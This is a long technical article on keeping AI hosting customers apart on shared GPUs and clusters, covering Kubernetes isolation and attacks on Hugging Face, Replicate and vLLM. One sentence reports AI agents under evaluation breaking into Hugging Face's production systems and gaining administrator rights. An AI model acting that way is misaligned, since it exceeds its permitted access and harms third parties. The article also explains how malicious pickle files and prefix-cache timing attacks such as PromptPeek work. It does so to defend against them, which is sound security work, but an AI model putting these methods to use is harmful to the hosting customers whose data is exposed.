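None of the three papers tested Rowhammer under MIG. GPUHammer argues that MIG would stop one tenant from flipping another's bits, because each instance uses separate memory channels, so the tenants' data is never in neighbouring rows. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether MIG would stop GPUBreach, in which the attacker corrupts its own page table. If bit flips were possible on a GPU with MIG, the outcome would depend on whether the hardware stopped a false page-table entry from reaching another instance's memory. GPUBreach lists this as unknown.

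Researchers have also tested whether one MIG tenant can learn about another by measuring small delays. In Behind Bars, Gu and colleagues used an H100 with two instances. When a program starts a calculation on the GPU, the driver issues a memory barrier, a command that keeps memory operations in order. Barriers in one instance slowed a certain type of read in the other, even though each instance has its own part of the cache. By timing these reads, an attacker could tell when the neighbour's model server started each calculation. From the pattern, the attacker could work out which language model was running and roughly how many tokens were in the prompt and the answer.

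*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more leaks on the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The GPU can use the processor's memory, and hardware counters track how often it accesses each block of data. After 256 accesses to a block, a counter alerts the driver, which moves the block to the GPU's own memory.

MIG instances share these counters. In one test, a process accessed a block almost 256 times and then paused while a second process accessed hundreds of other blocks. Once the second process had used about 360 to 380 counters, none were left, and the first process's block no longer moved when it should have. This happened whether or not the processes were in separate MIG instances. The other leak came from the driver, which handles these moves for all instances and responds more slowly when a neighbour keeps it busy. The researchers used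 these delays to identify language models with about 90% accuracy or higher and to estimate the number of tokens processed with an average error of 4.6.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the connection between the chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share that connection. The leak is coarse, as NVIDIA says, because the law firm could learn which model the hospital uses and how long its prompts are, but not their contents. Many customers can accept this, though Gu and colleagues point out that prompt lengths can hint at the type of task.

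The driver is a larger gap in isolation because containers with separate MIG instances on the GH200 still use the same kernel-mode driver. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that driver can bypass the partition. On some other systems, a provider can give each MIG instance its own virtual machine and driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support this on the GH200.

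## Hugging Face, Replicate and DigitalOcean: from one container to other customers' data

Copy Fail, the toolkit flaws and Rowhammer broke a boundary inside one machine. A Kubernetes cluster connects its machines through a common network and control plane, and through credentials stored on the nodes. Code in one pod can use these connections to reach other customers' data, sometimes without exploiting any software flaw.

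In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Wiz tested how far an ordinary customer could get from one container toward other customers' data at Hugging Face, Replicate and DigitalOcean, which run customers' models on shared machines. The results depended mostly on the access rules each company had set for its cluster.

### What code in a pod can reach

The API server is the part of the control plane that receives requests to create, read or change objects in the cluster. Programs in pods can also send it these requests, using an identity called a service account. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for this account, which works like a password, in the pod's file system, where an attacker who takes over a model server can read it. Most model servers never call the API server, so operators can turn this off, as Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends.

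Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what each identity may do. An administrator defines a role, such as permission to read pods, and grants it to a user or service account for one Kubernetes namespace or for the whole cluster. Some permissions give more access than their names suggest. Anyone who can list secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys, can also read their contents. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can attach its secrets to a new pod or run the pod under any service account there. The Kubernetes documentation therefore advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to give different tenants separate namespaces. Permission to "get" a node's proxy looks read-only, but it lets the holder run commands in every pod on that node without the cluster's audit log recording them.

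RBAC covers requests to the API server, not traffic between pods. By default, every pod can connect to every other pod in the cluster, whatever its namespace, and the traffic is unencrypted. Administrators restrict these connections with network policies. Once a policy for incoming traffic applies to a pod, the pod accepts only the connections that some policy allows, plus those from its own node. Outgoing connections work the same way. To separate tenants, an administrator usually starts with a policy that allows nothing, then adds the few connections each service needs. For example, the hospital's model server needs to accept requests from the gateway its users connect to, but not from the law firm's pods.

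Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes several gaps. The policies have no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports and enforces them. As of version 1.36, an administrator cannot set a standard policy for all namespaces at once, so a new customer's namespace is open until someone adds one. A pod also can't block connections from its own node. Network policies don't cover fast networks that bypass the kernel, which is why Isambard-AI needed a modified driver.

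RBAC can allow a customer to create pods, but it doesn't restrict the settings of those pods. Administrators use admission policies for that, which check the description of each new pod before the control plane accepts it. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels:

| Pod setting | Privileged level | Baseline level | Restricted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
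| Attaching a host directory | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Using the host's IPC namespace | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Adding capabilities to inspect or change network traffic | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Running as root | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Running without a requested seccomp filter | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A pod with the equivalent of vLLM's `--ipc=host` option would fail the Baseline check. vLLM's official image would fail the Restricted check unless the operator ran it under its ordinary user account instead of root. A namespace's labels set the level, so administrators must prevent tenants from editing them.

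Nodes rented from a cloud company usually also have an identity in that company's access system. Programs on the node get credentials for this identity from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. If pods can reach that address, any customer's code can act as the node. On Amazon's cloud, the operator can prevent this by limiting the service's replies to one network hop, so that they reach the node's own programs but normally not a pod.

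### Sharing with colleagues and sharing with strangers

How strict these rules need to be depends on who shares the cluster. The first case in Kubernetes' multi-tenancy guide is several teams in one organisation, whose engineers often have accounts on the cluster and work with its objects directly. Between such teams, RBAC mostly has to prevent mistakes, such as one team deleting another's service. Quotas cap what each namespace may use, so one team can't take all the GPUs.

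The guide's other case is a software company that runs a separate copy of its program for each customer. These customers never see Kubernetes and have no accounts on the cluster, and the company knows what is in the pods because it wrote the program. A company that hosts customers' models lacks that knowledge. For untrusted code, the guide often recommends sandboxing, running each pod in a virtual machine or on a separate kernel.

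Engineers use "hard" multi-tenancy to mean strong separation between tenants who don't trust each other, and "soft" multi-tenancy to mean weaker separation. The guide warns that these terms have no single definition, so a hospital offered hard multi-tenancy should ask which parts of the system the provider separates.

Some defaults that are convenient when colleagues share a cluster are risky when the tenants are strangers. The cluster's name server answers queries about services in every namespace, so the law firm could look up likely names to find out whether the hospital is a customer. Storage volumes belong to the whole cluster and can outlast the namespace that used them. The guide recommends deleting them automatically if tenants share a storage class, because otherwise a new customer might receive a volume that still holds someone else's model.

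Kubernetes operators, programs that manage applications in the cluster, can also weaken the separation because many of them work across namespaces. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) studies the resulting vulnerabilities.

A provider can also give each tenant a virtual control plane, with its own API server and database. Tenants then administer what looks like their own cluster and can't see each other's objects. But tenants normally still share nodes, and according to the guide, virtual control planes don't solve isolation problems on those nodes.

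### Model files that run code

Wiz's researchers got into Hugging Face's cluster with a model file. Many developers save PyTorch models in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects in memory, and some of these instructions make Python call a function named in the file. An ordinary model file uses them to recreate the arrays that hold the weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs a command on the machine. Loading an untrusted pickle file can therefore amount to running a stranger's program. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the same kind of attack in a study of Google's Vertex AI service.

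Nicolas Patry developed safetensors as a safer alternative. A safetensors file has a header listing each array's name, number format, dimensions and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions to call functions, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory. According to Hugging Face, the security firm Trail of Bits has audited safetensors.

Safetensors does not show whether someone has altered the weights, and it does not cover the Python code that some developers publish with their models. A provider can convert customers' pickle files to safetensors, but it normally has to load each file first, and should do so in an isolated environment.

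Hugging Face considered banning pickle but decided against it because so many developers still used the format. Instead, it scans pickle files and puts warnings on suspicious ones. These warnings help people about to download a model, but they did not protect Hugging Face's own servers, because at the time of Wiz's test the company still ran flagged models when a user asked for a prediction.

### Hugging Face: a node's identity and an open registry

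In a test published in April 2024, Wiz researchers modified a copy of GPT-2, a small public language model, so that loading it would run their code. They uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model and requested a prediction. Hugging Face's servers loaded the file, and the code ran in a pod on Amazon EKS.

The pod could reach the node's metadata service, which gave the researchers the node's cloud identity. Amazon lets a node exchange this identity for a Kubernetes token, but the request must include the cluster's name. After guessing a few names without success, the researchers found the name in a label on the virtual machines, which the node's identity let them list. With the token, they listed the cluster's pods and read secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could then have reached other customers' models, but did not describe doing so itself.

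The mistake was to let pods reach the node's cloud identity. Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default on EKS and recommends the one-hop limit. Although Wiz refers to container escape techniques, the steps it describes did not need a flaw in the kernel or the container runtime. RBAC did not fail either, because the API server gave a node's rights to someone with a node's credentials.

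The researchers also tested Spaces, a Hugging Face service that hosts small AI applications. Customers supply the build instructions, and Hugging Face builds and runs the image. The running container was well isolated, so the researchers put their code in a build instruction instead, which ran in Hugging Face's build environment. From there they could reach an internal registry and download or overwrite any image in it, including other customers' images.

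An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with a malicious version. A node that pulled the image by its digest would have rejected the replacement, but one that pulled it by tag would have run it. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries and limiting who can reach them.

Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the attack, but it did not describe the individual fixes. It had also tightened the separation between the areas where it runs models and its other systems, and it started using Wiz's commercial products to check its cloud settings and look for vulnerabilities.

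In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems and gained administrator rights on several clusters. Nanos and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no admission policy there to reject privileged pods or pods that mount host directories.

### Replicate: a trusted container in the customer's pod

Replicate's customers upload whole container images, which they build with Cog, the company's tool for packaging a model with its libraries and a web server. Wiz's researchers could therefore run code on Replicate just by using the service. They reported their findings to the company in January 2024 and published them that May in *The risk in malicious AI models*.

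The pod was not privileged, and it had no service account token, so the researchers could not use the API server. But all containers in a pod share a network namespace, and Replicate had placed one of its own containers in the customer's pod. That container ran a program called director, which sent the model its instructions and communicated with the rest of Replicate. It had an open connection to a Redis database that held a queue of requests from many customers.

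The connection was unencrypted. The customer's container also had the NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN capabilities, which let the researchers inspect and manipulate traffic in the shared network namespace. They did not know the queue's password, but director had already logged in, so they could insert their own commands into its connection.

The researchers used a second account of their own as the victim. They took one of its requests out of the queue, changed the address Replicate would notify about the result, and put the request back. Their own server then received the prompt and the answer, and they showed that it could also change the answer. According to Wiz, an attacker could have read the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers.

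A network policy could not have separated the two containers, because it applies to the whole pod. Any policy that let director connect to the queue would also have let the customer's container connect. An admission policy would have been more useful. The Baseline level forbids pods from adding either capability, but a container may still have NET_RAW because some runtimes grant it by default. The Restricted level requires containers to drop both.

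Replicate's engineers knew that internal traffic needed encryption but thought the containers' network isolation gave them more time to add it, according to the company's post *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. The engineers had missed that director and the model shared a network namespace. Replicate removed the two capabilities from all model containers on 2 February 2024, less than 24 hours after Wiz advised it to. It has encrypted all internal traffic from model pods since 20 February. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

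### One container escape at three providers

These changes did not protect the queue's password from someone with access to the node. Wiz's researchers later returned to Replicate with CVE-2024-0132, the flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit that gave a container access to the host's files. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, who presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, found the password in the information that Linux keeps about running processes. It gave them access to the same central queue, which held prompts and answers for public and private models.

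Because customers shared one queue, the escape endangered customers on every other node. If each customer had a separate queue and password, the attacker would have obtained only the passwords in use on the compromised node. Encrypting the traffic does not help once an attacker can log in to the queue, and removing capabilities from a container does not restrict an attacker who has escaped from it.

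At Paperspace, DigitalOcean's platform for AI developers, the researchers used the same flaw and found Kubernetes credentials among the node's files. They used these to list more than 700 nodes and read secrets. According to their presentation, customers' secrets, source code and models were exposed. The RBAC rules were too permissive. A node needs credentials to do its work, but not access to the secrets of customers whose pods run on other nodes. Giving each customer a separate node would have done little to contain an attacker with these credentials.

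Wiz worked with Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the issues, but the presentation does not describe what the two companies changed.

In their talk *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the two researchers added Microsoft's Azure to the comparison. The abstract lists three outcomes from the same flaw, without matching them to the providers. One test had only a minor impact. In another, the researchers moved on to other systems and triggered a response from the provider's security team. The third ended in a complete takeover of the service. The researchers started from a standard customer workload each time, so the difference probably came from what each provider had put around the container.

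### The 2026 audit of GPU clouds

Two years after Wiz's first tests, SemiAnalysis found similar mistakes at companies that rent out GPUs. Its audit of 25 providers and 32 clusters included the container-escape retest and the poorly configured vCluster installation described earlier. In the vCluster installation, the team ran code in a second tenant account that it also owned.

The shared control plane in that cluster also let the team see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the nodes. The kubelets' public addresses were dangerous because anyone with the right credentials can use a kubelet to run commands in any pod on its node. Nanos and colleagues do not say whether their working demonstration used the kubelets, the missing network policy or another weakness.

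At another provider, tenants viewed measurements of their machines on a dashboard. The dashboard showed each tenant only its own data, but the key it used could read every tenant's data from the underlying database. The team used the key to query the database directly and got measurements and logs for banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The data included pod names, how busy the GPUs were, how many requests vLLM servers received and how quickly they began to answer. With one query, the team obtained information similar to what researchers have inferred about neighbours on a divided GPU by timing memory reads.

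Two more providers had misconfigured InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPU servers. InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys, and machines should be visible to each other only if they share a partition. One provider had created a new partition but left the default one active. The team saw 532 host names and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers, and stopped the test there. At the other provider, the team's four machines belonged both to their own partition and to the default one, which contained every machine on the network. They could find 80 machines but could not exchange test messages with each other. This provider had also not set the key that prevents an unauthorised machine from changing the network's configuration. The team did not report reading data from other machines at either provider.

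The audit also found a problem with NVIDIA's BlueField cards, which are network cards with their own processors and operating system. Providers use them to enforce the rules that separate tenants' networks. By default, the host's administrator can reach the card's operating system and replace its software. In a GPU cloud that administrator is often the tenant, who could then change the rules meant to confine them. Nanos and colleagues had checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one host where this access was open. Reinstalling the host does not remove altered software from the card, so the next tenant could inherit it. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks access from the host.

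The audit shows that these mistakes occur at commercial providers, but not how common they are. The team tested clusters that providers had given it, and SemiAnalysis had earlier counted 209 providers in the market. Nanos and colleagues do not name the providers with the worst problems or say how many made each mistake, so readers cannot check the results. SemiAnalysis also sells research, and part of the article is only for paying subscribers.

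The sample could be biased in either direction. Providers have a reason to prepare a cluster well before submitting it for a rating, so other clusters may be worse. But the provider that had left out the InfiniBand key said it had rushed to hand over the machines before finishing its usual set-up, so its paying customers may have had better protection. Nanos and colleagues report that every provider either confirmed in writing that it had fixed the problems or let the team verify the fix.

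The company behind vCluster responded that the provider had followed neither its guidance nor SemiAnalysis's criteria, both of which call for private nodes. It said that only rules about where pods could run separated the machines, so a node could pass from one tenant to another without being reinstalled. The company's guidance recommends private nodes by default for production, and shared nodes for development, testing and teams that trust each other.

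vCluster has a commercial interest in blaming the configuration, and it says SemiAnalysis's criteria name its product as the reference implementation, so the two companies' agreement is not independent confirmation. But the Kubernetes guide gives the same warning about shared nodes. Private nodes are expensive for small customers. The hospital's model fits on one GPU, but GPU servers often have eight, and with a private node the other seven would be idle unless the hospital had other work for them.

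## Shared model servers: many customers inside one container

A provider can serve the hospital and the law firm from one model server instead of giving each customer a separate node or container. Only the server's code then keeps their prompts and answers apart, because there is no container boundary between the two customers.

### Why providers share a server

A GPU can generate text for many users almost as fast as for one. With one user, a server on the A6000 can generate at most 48 tokens per second, because reading the weights for each token takes about 0.021 seconds. With a batch of 20 requests, the server generates 20 tokens each time it reads the weights, which raises the limit to about 960 tokens per second in total. The real gain is smaller because the server also reads each request's KV cache.

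Sharing also doubles the memory left for caches on that card, from 16 GB to 32 GB, because the server stores the weights only once. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that model servers add new requests to the running batch as soon as there is room. When the hospital has no requests running, the law firm's requests can use the whole GPU.

However, a programming mistake can mix up customers' data. In August 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed that a calculation on the GPU could produce a number too large to store, making the server read the wrong user's data. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says a user could then receive part or all of another user's result from the same batch. Version 0.27.0 fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) rates its severity at only 5.3 out of 10, partly because it is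 hard for an attacker to trigger.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists other such flaws. One could expose data that earlier requests had left in GPU memory. Another let a single malformed request stop the server for every customer.

### Prefix caching

Before a model can answer, the server has to process the whole prompt and compute its KV cache. If a later request begins with the same text, prefix caching lets the server reuse the stored entries for that part and compute only the rest. The model still generates a new answer, but the first token arrives sooner.

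vLLM divides prompts into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and identifies each by a hash. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the hash covers the tokens in the block and the hash of the block before it. Two requests can therefore share a block only if everything up to its end is identical. When memory runs out, the server discards the blocks that it has gone longest without using.

The savings can be large. NVIDIA's *Streaming Tokens and Tools* describes a 52,000-token prompt whose first line changed from session to session. That line prevented reuse of everything after it, and the first token took 912 milliseconds to arrive. After NVIDIA's software removed the line, the first token took 169 milliseconds.

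Coding agents benefit most because they resend a growing conversation at every step. vLLM (2026) reports a cache hit rate above 96% on AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from real coding sessions. The median session had 43 turns, and the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

### What a fast answer reveals

Suppose the server processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second, and the network and the first token of the answer add 0.05 seconds. The hospital's prompts start with a patient's name, followed by 2,000 tokens of standard instructions. An attacker with access to the law firm's account knows the instructions, puts a guessed name in front of them and sends the result to the server. The time to the first token is about

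2,000 ÷ 10,000 + 0.05 = 0.25 seconds if nobody has sent this text recently, and

0.05 seconds if the hospital has.

The attacker therefore learns from a fast answer that the hospital has recently asked about this patient. The attacker can test each name only once, because the test itself puts the text in the cache.

The attack would be much harder if the name came after the instructions, because the server would reuse the instructions whatever name the attacker guessed. A correct guess would then save at most one more block of 16 tokens, or 1.6 milliseconds, which is easy to miss among ordinary network delays.

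### Auditing commercial services

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 commercial providers shared caches in this way (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They used two accounts of their own, a "victim" and an "attacker". The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each one token long, up to 25 times. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. For comparison, the team also timed entirely new random prompts.

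They collected 250 timings of each kind and tested statistically whether the two sets differed. To keep false alarms rare, they counted a difference only if the chance of it arising without caching was less than about one in 100 million.

The team detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Replicate, one customer could get a cache hit on another customer's prompt. OpenAI shared its cache between customers only for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the team told them about the results.

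In the audit, Gu and colleagues found the leak on real services, but the attack had limits. The signal was fairly stable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell to chance for very short ones. They also tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. They found no timing difference for DeepSeek, even though it reported cache hits in its responses, so a negative result does not prove that a provider had no cache.

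### PromptPeek: recovering a prompt token by token

Wu and colleagues did recover whole prompts, but on their own server. Their attack, PromptPeek, used the order in which answers came back instead of their speed. They ran Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on an A100 using SGLang, an open-source alternative to vLLM. Among waiting requests, SGLang first served those with the longest match in the cache.

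The attacker used a second language model to guess likely next tokens, then sent each guess as a separate request, along with filler requests that kept the server busy. If a guess matched the victim's prompt, the server answered it before the wrong guesses. The attacker added the matching token to the recovered text, then guessed the next one.

Wu and colleagues report a 95% success rate for attacks with no prior knowledge of the prompts, but this includes partial recoveries. They recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts completely and 236 in part. Recovery took an average of about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses per prompt, depending on the type of prompt and not counting the filler. Attackers who know the victim's template need far fewer. In one example, the attacker needed 60 requests to learn the gender, age, weight and height that a user had entered in a health form.

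The conditions favoured the attacker. Only one other user was sending prompts, and the attacker guessed with the same model that the server ran. In a separate test with more users, the recovered text became much shorter above 200 users because their requests pushed the target out of the cache. Those 200 users together sent less than one request per second. On a large service, the attacker's requests might also reach a different GPU from the victim's, which the team did not test. According to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), current versions of SGLang serve requests in order of arrival by default, so the original attack would not work on them unless the settings were changed.

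### Does a busy server hide the signal?

Other customers' traffic makes response times less predictable. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this on a vLLM server with real users. When only those users were sending requests, a cached prompt was faster than an uncached one in 79% of comparisons. After Abu Bakar added two programs that sent a steady stream of requests, the share fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Tests on a quiet server can therefore exaggerate the danger of an attack that times single answers.

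Sun and Xiao found a signal that traffic disrupts less. A model server processes tokens in steps, with a maximum number per step. If it can skip part of one prompt, every request waiting behind that prompt moves forward. The attacker sends a group of short requests just before the test prompt and another just after it, then counts how many steps the server needs to answer them.

The experiment used one vLLM server at up to half its capacity and replayed traffic recorded from a real service. For texts of at least 256 tokens, a single test was almost always right. It was at least 98 percentage points more likely to report "cached" when the text was in the cache than when it wasn't. When requests were spread over two or four servers, the method worked only for texts of 4,096 tokens or more, and less reliably. In either case, the attacker still needs a candidate text to test.

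A simple defence, delaying the answer to a cache hit until it looks like a miss, also fails against this attack because the requests waiting behind the hit still finish early. Random delays on every answer can hide the difference, but on an idle server they had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds, which would make users wait longer than they would without the cache.

### Cache salts

vLLM's solution is to give each customer a separate part of the cache. A request can include a cache salt, a value that the server adds to the hash of the first block. If *H* is the hash function and *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the tokens in each block, the hashes are

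*h*₁ = *H*(salt, *T*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *T*₂)

and so on. A different salt changes *h*₁ and therefore every later hash too. If the hospital and the law firm have different salts, their requests never match in the cache, even if the text is identical.

vLLM describes this as protection "without compromising performance". That is true of the extra hashing, but the customers lose the chance to reuse each other's entries. Suppose 100 customers use the same 2,000 tokens of standard instructions. For a model built like Llama 3.1 8B, each token needs 131,072 bytes of cache, so the instructions take up

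2,000 × 131,072 bytes ≈ 0.26 GB.

A common cache stores them once. With 100 salts, the server has to process them 100 times, and storing every copy would take 26 GB.

How much separate caches slow responses depends on the traffic. Each customer can still reuse its own text, including earlier turns of a conversation, which probably account for most of the reuse in AgentX. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the benefit because different users rarely send long identical openings. But Abu Bakar quotes SafeKV figures in which fully separate caches added about 50% to the time to the first token for one large model. SafeKV, a research system that isolates only sensitive text, added about 12%.

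Sun and Xiao prove that a provider cannot avoid this trade-off. If customers get faster answers because of text that others have sent, they can learn something about that text. A provider could hide cache hits completely and still save computing time, but customers' answers would then be no faster. Sun and Xiao recommend salts and report that commercial services now generally limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account.

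Customers who must be isolated from each other need separate salts. If a reseller serves both the hospital and the law firm through one account, a salt for the account doesn't separate them, so the reseller has to supply one for each. Some services let the customer choose the salt. Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* explains that caching is automatic and that users control isolation with the salt. A provider that promises isolation should set the salt itself, because anyone who can choose another customer's salt can once again test for that customer's prompts.

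Salts also work only if the server applies them every time. GitLab lists a flaw in how vLLM ran OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. When the model used a tool, such as a search engine, the server resubmitted the conversation without its salt. The text then went into the common cache, where other customers could test for it.

### CVE-2026-22778: running code through a video

A timing attack reveals whether a text is in the cache. CVE-2026-22778, a vLLM vulnerability with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, let an attacker take over the server by sending it a link to a malicious video. vLLM's developers disclosed it on 2 February 2026.

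The attack combined two flaws. Operating systems normally place a program's data at random addresses, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. The first flaw was that vLLM's error message for an invalid image contained one of these addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this reduced the possibilities from four billion to about eight. The second flaw was in a library that vLLM used to decode video. Certain data made the decoder write past the end of its memory area, and the attacker could use this to run code on the server through a request that should only have supplied data.

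The project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), lists versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as vulnerable, but only if they serve a model that accepts video, so the hospital's text-only model would not have been at risk. By default, vLLM doesn't require a login. Setting an access key did not stop the attack, because one route processed requests before checking the key.

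Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* offered no workaround that met the company's standards, so operators had to update. The update removed memory addresses from error messages on only some routes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reported in June that newer routes still revealed them, and NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail* lists versions before 0.23.1rc0 as affected. A leaked address doesn't let an attacker run code by itself, but it makes another memory flaw easier to exploit.

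### What the container can and cannot limit

Red Hat warns that an attacker could run commands on the host. But if vLLM runs in a container, the attacker's code starts inside that container, with the same restrictions as the server.

| What the attacker tries to do | Does the container prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Read other customers' prompts and answers in the server | No |
| Change their answers or copy the model's weights | No |
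| Use access tokens or write to volumes that the operator gave the server | No |
| Connect to other pods | Only if network policies block the connection |
| Read the host's files or enter other containers | Yes, unless the attacker finds a way to escape |

If an attacker runs code inside the model server, the container can't protect customers' prompts, because the server has to read them and the attacker's code has the same permissions. Running vLLM as an ordinary user instead of root makes it harder to escape the container, but code running as that user can still read every prompt. A cache salt doesn't prevent this either, since it only controls which requests can reuse a cache entry.

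Network policies matter even if the attacker can't run code. Version 0.14.1 also fixed a flaw that let users make the server send requests to internal addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24779*, an attacker could use it to reach management services in the cluster.

Copy Fail was one way to escape a container, but only for attackers who could already run code in it. CVE-2026-22778 let people who could only send requests run that code. On a node with an old version of vLLM and an unpatched kernel, an attacker could have combined the two to take control of the host, starting with a video link.

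The provider can put a container boundary between the hospital's prompts and the law firm's only by running a separate server for each, which requires a second copy of the weights and makes batches smaller. It could limit the expense by offering separate servers only to customers with sensitive data and letting the others share one.

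## gVisor, Kata Containers and virtual machines: adding a second boundary

If the hospital and the law firm each have a model server in an ordinary container, both servers still use the host's kernel and GPU driver. A provider can put a second boundary around each container, usually without asking customers to change their images. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, handles most of a container's system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. Kata Containers, another open-source project, runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. For model servers, the main difference between the two is where the GPU driver runs.

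### gVisor: a program in place of the kernel

gVisor redirects a container's system calls to a program called the sentry, which has its own code for handling files, processes, memory and network connections. The sentry sometimes has to call the host's kernel to do this work, but according to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it does not simply pass on the container's call. A seccomp filter also limits which calls the sentry can make, in case an attacker takes it over. The documentation gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw that attackers reached through the system calls for namespaces and capabilities. Under gVisor, those calls go to the sentry's code, which doesn't contain the flaw.

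The sentry can't handle GPU calls this way, because only NVIDIA's driver can control the hardware. gVisor therefore includes a component called nvproxy, which forwards these calls. When vLLM reserves GPU memory, `libcuda.so` makes an `ioctl` call as in any container, but the sentry receives it. If gVisor supports the command, nvproxy copies its parameters, translates any memory addresses and file references in them, and makes the same call to the host's kernel-mode driver.

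All containers on the host therefore still share that driver. gVisor blocks the commands it doesn't support, so an attacker can't reach some of the driver's code. Its developers chose which commands to support by running many GPU programs and seeing what they needed. But a container can still exploit a driver flaw in a supported command through gVisor. nvproxy also doesn't check the memory that a program asks the GPU to access directly. The developers tell users to keep NVIDIA's driver up to date whether or not they use gVisor.

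Updating the driver can be harder with gVisor. NVIDIA may change the format of these calls in any release, so gVisor accepts only the exact driver versions it has code for. It supports the versions that Google offers in its Kubernetes service and drops support for others. When NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw, an operator may have to wait for gVisor to support the new driver before installing the fix. An operator can make gVisor treat an unsupported driver version as a supported one, but the developers don't support this.

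The choice of GPUs is also limited. In April 2025, gVisor's code documentation on pkg.go.dev listed five supported models, the T4, L4, A100, A10G and H100. gVisor's developers expect other GPUs of the same generations to work. gVisor doesn't give containers the device files that MIG mainly uses, so a provider may not be able to use MIG with gVisor.

Landon Clipp, an engineer who worked at the GPU cloud company Lambda, rejected gVisor. In the KubeFM interview *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), Clipp argues that gVisor doesn't work for GPU workloads because Google has to update it for every driver release. That is too strong as a general statement, since gVisor's developers continuously test PyTorch and language models on it, but it is a reasonable objection for a provider that wants to offer new GPUs and drivers as soon as they come out.

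gVisor's developers describe the loss of speed as negligible for programs that keep the GPU busy, because nvproxy does little more than copy and forward each request. They give no measurements for language models. The claim is plausible for generating text, but starting a server also involves reading many gigabytes of files through the sentry. A provider should measure start-up and text generation separately on its own models. The documentation also warns that programs may crash while downloading large models, because gVisor can reach the host's limit on the number of separate memory areas. Raising the limit solves this.

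### Kata Containers: a GPU driver for each pod

With Kata Containers, the provider usually gives the virtual machine a whole GPU, which is called GPU passthrough. The host first attaches the GPU to `vfio-pci`, a small driver that hands a device over to a virtual machine, so NVIDIA's driver doesn't control that GPU on the host.

According to the Kata Containers documentation, when an engineer submits a pod that needs a GPU, the kubelet reserves one on the node. Kata's runtime queries the kubelet to identify the GPU, then starts a virtual machine with that GPU attached. The virtual machine boots its own Linux kernel, loads NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver and creates the GPU's device files. An agent inside the virtual machine adds these files and the driver libraries to the container, then starts the model server.

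When the server calls `libcuda.so`, the call goes to the driver in the virtual machine's kernel (the guest kernel). That driver controls the GPU directly, but the host's IOMMU limits the GPU to the virtual machine's memory, so the driver can't use the GPU to read the rest of the host's memory.

Kata also lets the provider update the driver for one customer at a time. The driver is part of the file system from which Kata starts its virtual machines, so the provider can give the hospital a new driver while the law firm keeps the old one, even on the same server. Each customer's model server still has to restart and reload its weights for an update, but the provider doesn't have to interrupt them all at once.

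The main drawback is that each pod needs at least one whole GPU. The hospital and the law firm could share a GPU under gVisor, with the risks of time-slicing, but they need two with this form of passthrough. Each virtual machine also needs memory for its own kernel and system software.

### Building a GPU container service

Clipp built a service that runs customer-supplied container images on GPUs. The service used Kata Containers with QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. Most of the difficulties came from software designed to run with NVIDIA's driver on the host.

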